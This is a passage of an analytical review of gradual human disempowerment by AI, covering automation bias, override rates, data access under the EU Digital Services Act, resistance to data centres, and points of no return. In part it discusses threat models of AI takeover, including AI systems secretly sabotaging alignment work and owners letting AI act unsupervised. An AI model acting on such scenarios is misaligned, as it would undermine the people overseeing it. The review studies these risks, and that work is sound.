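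The opposite error is also possible, because three people who approve whatever an AI adviser recommends count as a wholly human coalition. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. An organisation could meet such a requirement by appointing people who have neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree. The requirement would be more useful if it also covered how long people have to decide and how often they overrule the AI system, both of which Boudreaux lists among the trends to watch.

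The counts also don't show whether an AI system does what people want. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses social choice theory to address that question. It treats the AI system as a rule that turns people's conflicting preferences into an outcome, and applies the theory's standard criteria to that rule. One criterion is that if everyone prefers A to B, the rule should not choose B. The two methods measure different things, since a system could meet such criteria and still hold every seat on a committee.

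Many important decisions in an economy also lack the written voting rules that a committee has. For example, nobody votes on how banks as a whole assess borrowers. Anyone trying to count coalitions there would first have to decide whose agreement matters and how much weight to give a mortgage decision compared with a decision about office furniture.

### Why slow drift is hard to detect

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the composition of coalitions over time, because no single change may look serious. Long-term tracking is harder than it sounds, even for something researchers already measure. Suppose people's warmth towards the other party falls by 0.2 points a year on the feeling thermometer. Two surveys each question 1,500 randomly chosen people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Then:

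standard error of the difference = 25 × √(1/1,500 + 1/1,500) ≈ 0.91 points

A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.8 points here. A drift of 0.2 points a year takes about nine years to reach that size. Even then, the surveys would have only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to increase it. The chance of detection would reach 80 per cent after nearly thirteen years.

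Larger surveys shorten the wait, but not in proportion to their cost. Surveying 6,000 people each time instead of 1,500 would cut it from nine years to about four and a half. Questioning the same 1,500 people both times would cut it to about five years if their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, though many of them would drop out. Switching between self-completed surveys and live interviews can also hide the drift, because results from the two methods differ by 6 to 8 points, as much as 30 to 40 years of drift.

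Researchers can already detect faster trends. Americans' ratings of the opposite party have fallen by about 0.6 points a year since 2016, and two surveys of this size taken about three years apart would detect that decline. But the surveys couldn't identify the cause, because parties, news media and the economy all change over the same period. They also couldn't show whether a slow drift would continue or level off. In the accumulation model, it would level off if old effects faded fast enough.

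The same problems would affect a study of officials who rely on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases in human control of military systems may go undetected until people have given up their authority. It suggests long-term studies and methods similar to time-series forecasting, but says researchers first need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. A government could make it easier to tell whether AI caused any changes by introducing a system in randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the others for several years. The comparison would end once every office had the system.

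### Override rates and automation bias

The simplest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject. But a low rate is hard to interpret, because people should rarely reject recommendations that are usually right. Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 recommendations in each of two years:

| | First year | Second year, with a better AI system |
|---|---|---|
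| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations she catches | 60 | 4 |
| Override rate | 6% | 0.4% |
| Share of wrong recommendations she catches | 60% | 20% |
| Mistakes that get through | 40 | 16 |

The override rate falls to a fifteenth of what it was, mostly because the AI system makes fewer mistakes. More worryingly, she now catches only a fifth of the mistakes it does make. Because fewer claimants are harmed by mistakes, claimants and her manager have little reason to complain. An office could track the share she catches by mixing a few deliberately wrong recommendations into her work, provided someone corrected them before they reached a claimant.

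Experiments also test for automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting evidence against them. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

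Recent experiments have found fairly low rates of automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of responses from the general public showed the bias, compared with 3.9 per cent from cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The study measured only whether people followed incorrect advice, so it could not detect problems they overlooked. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a rate of about 7 per cent, but AI assistance improved participants' overall performance. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an effect.

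Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own field, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. This is reassuring about doctors and judges, but less so about overworked clerks who gain nothing by questioning a recommendation.

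These are all single measurements, but the argument about gradual loss of control concerns change over years. Courts provide a little evidence of change. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that automated recommendations had less influence over time, the opposite of what gradual loss of control predicts. It would be rash to generalise from this result, because judges are unusually independent and the tools were risk assessments, which are much narrower than current AI systems. The review also describes the first randomised field trial of a decision aid for judges, which found no effect in a sample of 1,891, and calls for longer studies of how often people override recommendations.

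Surveys of AI use in government can show how widely AI has spread, but a count of agencies with AI tools doesn't distinguish software that corrects spelling from software that decides who gets a pension. To help measure how much control has passed to AI, a survey would have to record what each system decides, who can overrule it and how often they do. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues looked at individuals, so it also can't show how many of a ministry's decisions people still make.

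### Access to platform data

Researchers need records of what users saw to learn whether ranking systems divide people, and these records have become harder to get. In 2023, Twitter withdrew its free research API, which let software request data. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts on its platforms. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that outsiders therefore have less of the data they need to check whether new safety measures work.

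The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to provide some of this data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and offers researchers two routes:

- **Article 40(12)** covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts, likes and shares. It has applied since 2023.
- **Article 40(4)** covers internal data and requires approval from a national regulator. It came fully into effect in October 2025.

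The internal data matters more for slow effects. According to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, it can include what individual users saw and the results of companies' own tests of their algorithms. If a platform kept a random group of users on an older feed for years, as Twitter did with 1 per cent of its users, its data would provide part of the missing comparison. The data still wouldn't show how society would have developed if nobody had used the new feed.

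Researchers can't easily request data they don't know exists, so platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data. The data about the platforms comes from the platforms themselves, and Victor Alamercery of the European Commission suggested that researchers compare it with other sources, such as advertising registers and court documents.

#### The case against X

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act, in its first decision of this kind. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that €40 million of this was for failing to give researchers access to public data. X approved no applications in the first five months after the duty took effect. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications, and it told the Commission that only three employees, all part-time, assessed them. The access it offered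 matched a service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has agreed to provide free access, process applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from automatically collecting public data. X has six months from July 2026 to carry out the plan, and an external audit will follow. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the plan insufficient. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) adds that a tracker of researchers' applications to X recorded no one receiving direct access, and that a court could still change the rules. The law has forced X to make these commitments, but the next round of applications will better show whether researchers get the data.

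#### Access to AI assistants

The Commission extended these duties to an AI assistant for the first time in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says OpenAI must comply by January 2027, including by giving approved researchers access to data. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Researchers might therefore get data on how ChatGPT answers questions about an election, but not on how it advises someone about a quarrel with their sister.

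Companies must also assess the risks of their services each year and pay for independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the resulting reports don't establish whether the companies keep users safe. Regulators can sometimes get more information. Britain's High Court ruled in October 2026 that Meta, TikTok and X must give the regulator Ofcom extensive data on user activity and harmful content (LBC, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). The ruling doesn't give independent researchers access to that data.

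All these rules concern online services, so they could help to establish whether AI divides people, but they don't give access to a hospital's or a ministry's records of who overruled its AI system. Evidence about delegation will have to come from other audits.

### Whether the claim can be tested

An auditor with the right records can detect a loss of control that the public overlooks, just as an accountant can find a fraud that no customer has noticed. The claim that control is being lost unnoticed is therefore testable, unless its supporters treat every failure to find a loss as a sign that it is well hidden.

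Vague terms can also make the claim untestable. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what "loss of control" means, although the term already appears in laws and company policies. Without an agreed definition, two people can look at a government that uses AI everywhere but still has a minister sign its decisions, and disagree about whether it has lost control.

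With definitions and records in place, several findings would count against the claim that control is passing to AI systems unnoticed:

- Over ten years of growing AI use, officials catch a steady or rising share of deliberately planted mistakes.
- People who draw up options without AI rarely find one that the decision-makers prefer to those on the AI system's shortlist.
- Wholly human coalitions can still settle the most important decisions, and the people in them regularly reject AI advice.
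- The public can say fairly accurately which decisions AI systems make, and large new delegations lead to open debate before they take effect.
- Offices randomly chosen to adopt AI early show no greater loss of human influence after several years than offices that adopted it late.

No single result would settle the matter. If officials in one country kept catching mistakes, for example, officials elsewhere might not.

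A reassuring result is stronger evidence when the test was more likely to find a problem if one existed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a ministry is losing control of its decisions. An audit would detect the loss of control 60 per cent of the time if it were happening, and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. If the audit finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 15 per cent. If the audit could detect the problem only 10 per cent of the time, the same result would lower the probability only to about 29 per cent. Most current evidence is closer to the second case, because short experiments and satisfaction surveys have little chance of detecting a slow change in who decides.

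Several of the better tests also need an early measurement for comparison. If a ministry first plants mistakes to test its staff after ten years of using AI, it will learn how many they catch, but not whether they used to catch more.

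## Resistance, correction and the point of no return

An audit that finds a loss of control is useful only if people can still act on it. Whether people can still act depends on the balance between two kinds of feedback.

In reinforcing feedback, a change leads to more of the same change. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans. Its radiologists then read fewer scans and get worse at it, so the hospital sends even more scans to the software. Correcting feedback occurs when a change provokes opposition. Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* describes an example in Denver, where a 180,000-square-foot data centre went up across the street from a park in a historically polluted neighbourhood. Residents objected, and in May 2026 the city council stopped all applications for new data centres for a year. The first building stayed, but two more planned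 for the same site are on hold.

Nobody has measured which kind is stronger for AI as a whole. The answer probably depends on whether opposition grows or weakens as AI spreads.

### The case that people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out correction. He focuses on the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. In both, he writes, feedback only makes the danger worse, the public mostly looks on, there is little organised conflict, and every country follows much the same course. He attributes this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

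The criticism fits Kasirzadeh's surveillance example well, because there even the citizens' resistance makes things worse. It would be less fair to Christiano and Critch, who considered resistance and expected it to fail. Christiano's story includes early corrections, and Critch imagines citizens demanding a shutdown that would require a civil war.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of AI. One is interpretation, since people act on what they believe is happening. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it.

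Such beliefs can turn into organised movements, which provoke opposing ones. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled professionals.

Early choices can also limit later ones, an effect social scientists call path dependence. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846. The Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one width standard in the United States, which had used more than twenty. Both early limits on AI and early dependence on it could last in the same way.

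Countries also start with different institutions. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may absorb job losses with less conflict, while China's Communist Party can keep tighter control of both AI and public debate. Humans could therefore lose control in one country without losing it everywhere. The loss might still spread if the countries that adopted AI fastest became much more powerful than the rest.

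His last mechanisms are psychological. People can become attached to AI systems. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people also often try to restore freedom they feel is threatened, a response called reactance. One teenager may come to prefer an AI tutor to her friends, while her brother resents it for reporting him to their parents. Jedlička thinks such reactions could eventually contribute to the conflict between loyalists and radicals, though this is speculation.

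### When the conflict over AI is the crisis

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses people or improves itself so quickly that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting that point soon. In this scenario, their reaction becomes strong enough to redirect AI development and may even prevent the technology they feared. But a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

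If he is right, gradual loss of control might well include a visible crisis, the conflict over AI itself. Division would then result from resistance to AI, whereas in the five-link chain it prevents resistance. People in a country bitterly split over AI would at least have noticed the issue, but the country could still lose control if the loyalists won, or if the two sides came to hate each other too much to agree on any rules.

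The idea of a social singularity is hard to test. Jedlička says the timing and form of such upheavals are difficult to predict, and he doesn't specify how large a reaction must be to count as one, so almost any protest could look like an early sign. His criticism of the scenarios is more persuasive, because anyone who predicts a smooth loss of control should explain why resistance would fail.

### Why resistance might stop working

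Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that protest loses its force once states and firms no longer need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They also regard most direct limits on AI as temporary measures, because those who refuse to use AI lose ground to those who adopt it.

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose AI systems make some share of a society's important decisions. Each year, reinforcing feedback increases that share by a tenth of its current size. Correction reduces it by up to a fifth, but loses strength as people make fewer decisions:

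yearly change = AI share × (0.1 − 0.2 × human share)

| AI share of decisions | Points added | Points removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.8 | +1.2 |

People slowly regain control if AI makes less than 50 per cent of decisions. Past that point of no return, the AI share keeps growing until people decide nothing. If reinforcing feedback rises from 10 to 15 per cent a year, the point of no return falls to 25 per cent. A society where AI makes 40 per cent of decisions would then be past it without having handed over any more.

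If correction stayed at 20 per cent whatever share people held, it would be strong enough at every level and there would be no point of no return. Reactance could make correction stronger as AI spread. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the dispute is largely about whether people keep their power to resist once nobody needs their work.

### Resistance in the past and in 2026

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, are an awkward example for both sides. They show that people don't passively accept a technology that threatens their living. But Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, including those of the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. The Luddites also lost while Britain needed many workers and soldiers, so a general need for people did not protect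 those whose skills machines could replace.

But British workers as a whole were still needed, and later generations won legal unions and the vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that this longer recovery might not happen again, because AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The studios still needed their scripts and agreed to limits on the use of AI. This fits the explanation that resistance works when the other side needs people's labour, and suggests that a similar strike would be weaker if software could write scripts that audiences liked.

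Employees of AI companies are in a similar position. In 2026 some of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter by itself does a company little harm. Employees could also threaten to stop work, but that threat is strong only while companies need people to build their models.

#### Opposition to data centres

The campaigns against data centres are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because residents rely on local governments' legal power over land and permits rather than on withholding their labour. Denver7 counted nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties that had paused or banned new data centres by the end of September 2026.

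Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the number of active groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to rule out a data centre there, less than two weeks after the proposal became public. The opposition includes both conservatives and people on the left, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*.

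Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, found that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the figures were 45 projects and $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, so they overstate how much construction the campaigns prevented.

Many of the restrictions are also weak. Most are temporary, and some last only 90 days. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its one-year pause after two weeks, when a developer sued it for $100 million. New York has paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and legislators elsewhere hesitant to do the same. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause. In Pima County, Arizona, the pause doesn't apply to two projects already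 under way that residents had complained about, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

A company that one county turns away can also build in the next, which gets the tax revenue. This is a small-scale version of the competition Kulveit and colleagues describe. The campaigns still provide corrective feedback, and they show that people can have leverage that doesn't come from their work. But that leverage depends on courts and legislatures that uphold local decisions, and on councils that can afford to defend them.

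### Whether a sudden crisis would come first

Rapid progress in AI might not leave enough time for a gradual loss of control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, gives another reason to expect a more abrupt loss. It argues that the most distinctive version of the gradual account needs AI systems that stay moderately misaligned for years, meaning that they don't quite do what people want but don't try to seize power.

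The author doubts that this middle state would last, because people would put millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems were honest enough to help, they would make their successors more trustworthy, and the problem would shrink. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the main danger would be a takeover by power-seeking AI systems. The author allows that the middle state might persist, for example if AI systems neither helped much nor interfered.

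The post's author also makes a rough guess that everyone losing power in a world where people have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This guess doesn't count against gradual accounts in which alignment fails, such as Christiano's.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that faster and more dramatic failures may come first. He thinks people would face gradual disempowerment if they survived those. He also thinks it could happen quickly, because the point of no return can come long before the final outcome. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who guessed that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away.

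The objection is strong against scenarios that take decades and much weaker against short ones. If each year brought a 20 per cent chance of an abrupt takeover or a disaster that changed the course of AI, a gradual process that needed ten years would finish uninterrupted only about 11 per cent of the time. If it passed the point of no return after three years, it would get that far about 51 per cent of the time.

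A visible disaster wouldn't necessarily return control to people. It might frighten governments into strictly limiting AI, or persuade them to give emergency powers to whichever AI systems had performed best during it.

### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that powerful people will see the danger coming. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If alignment worked, they could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI whether their current course would cost them their power, and they would have every reason to listen. Because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, the paper argues, they could probably agree to stop. A gradual process would also give everyone more time to understand the problem.

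This is a good argument against the idea that nobody would notice, but it applies mainly to people at the top. The author accepts that most other people could lose their influence, and considers this a serious risk of concentrated power.

Giving everyone a personal AI adviser might spread the protection more widely. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by Kulveit or one of his co-authors, argues that this would help only a little, because companies and states would have AI representatives too and could afford much more computing power. Today, someone who sues a large company can sometimes outwit it, because both sides rely on human brains. A person relying on a cheap AI model would have less chance against a company using an expensive one.

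A company could also design its AI systems to share information and work together, while personal advisers would each serve a different user's goals. The author concludes that people would still need a state committed to preserving their power. This conclusion assumes that personal advisers would coordinate badly, but they might make it much easier for millions of people to organise. The author acknowledges the lack of a theory of how differences in AI capability affect bargaining. Their research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with each other, but had to cut the work back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

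People might also avoid truthful advisers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* includes a scenario in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat warnings from others as attacks on their status. The experiments on sycophancy make this more plausible, since participants preferred responses that took their side.

Mowshowitz thinks asking a well-aligned AI for a solution is a reasonable backup plan, but he warns that people may take irreversible steps before they ask. For example, a company can't take back a powerful model after releasing it for anyone to copy. Competitors may also all understand an accurate warning and still carry on, because each expects to lose if it stops alone.

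### What would make the loss permanent

People could lose a great deal of influence and later regain it. Lost skills, dependence on AI infrastructure, captured institutions and a lack of bargaining power would make regaining it much harder. The terminal state in Moon and Boudreaux's model probably comes well after the point of no return, because people could lose the means to reverse course while many groups still had a formal say.

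**Lost skills** are the easiest to restore, if some people still know the work and can teach it. An organisation can measure the loss now by having its staff handle a sample of cases without AI. The evidence so far is limited, because neither the experiments on automation bias nor the study of judges shows whether people could still do the work without the software.

**Dependence on infrastructure** is already partly visible. Data centres use just under 6 per cent of American electricity, and the research firm BloombergNEF projects about 20 per cent by 2035, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The local pauses mostly affect future construction, so existing data centres will probably stay. But electricity use doesn't show whether a hospital could manage without its AI systems. A hospital could test this by switching them off for a day under safe conditions, much as it tests its backup generators.

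**Captured institutions** would serve the AI industry, or the AI systems themselves, even when the public wanted something else. The signs are mixed. Hill County backed down when it was sued, and Colorado weakened its AI law. But other states have passed laws despite the industry's objections, and in July 2026 a House of Representatives committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own power grid upgrades. The industry clearly has considerable influence, but those laws and that vote would be hard to explain if it had already captured the institutions responsible for them.

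**Bargaining power** matters most, because people who still have it can demand that organisations retrain staff, replace AI systems or reform institutions. One measure of it is labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues also give a figure for consumer spending, about 70 per cent of the American economy, but labour's share is the better warning sign. Consumer spending could stay high if the government taxed AI profits to support people employers no longer needed.

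*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own companies and could tax income from AI heavily, so at least the owners would keep their power. Mowshowitz expects owners to let their AI systems act independently, since those who insisted on supervising them would fall behind. His prediction hasn't been tested on the scale he has in mind. Employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, so the loss of bargaining power seems to have advanced the least of the four conditions.
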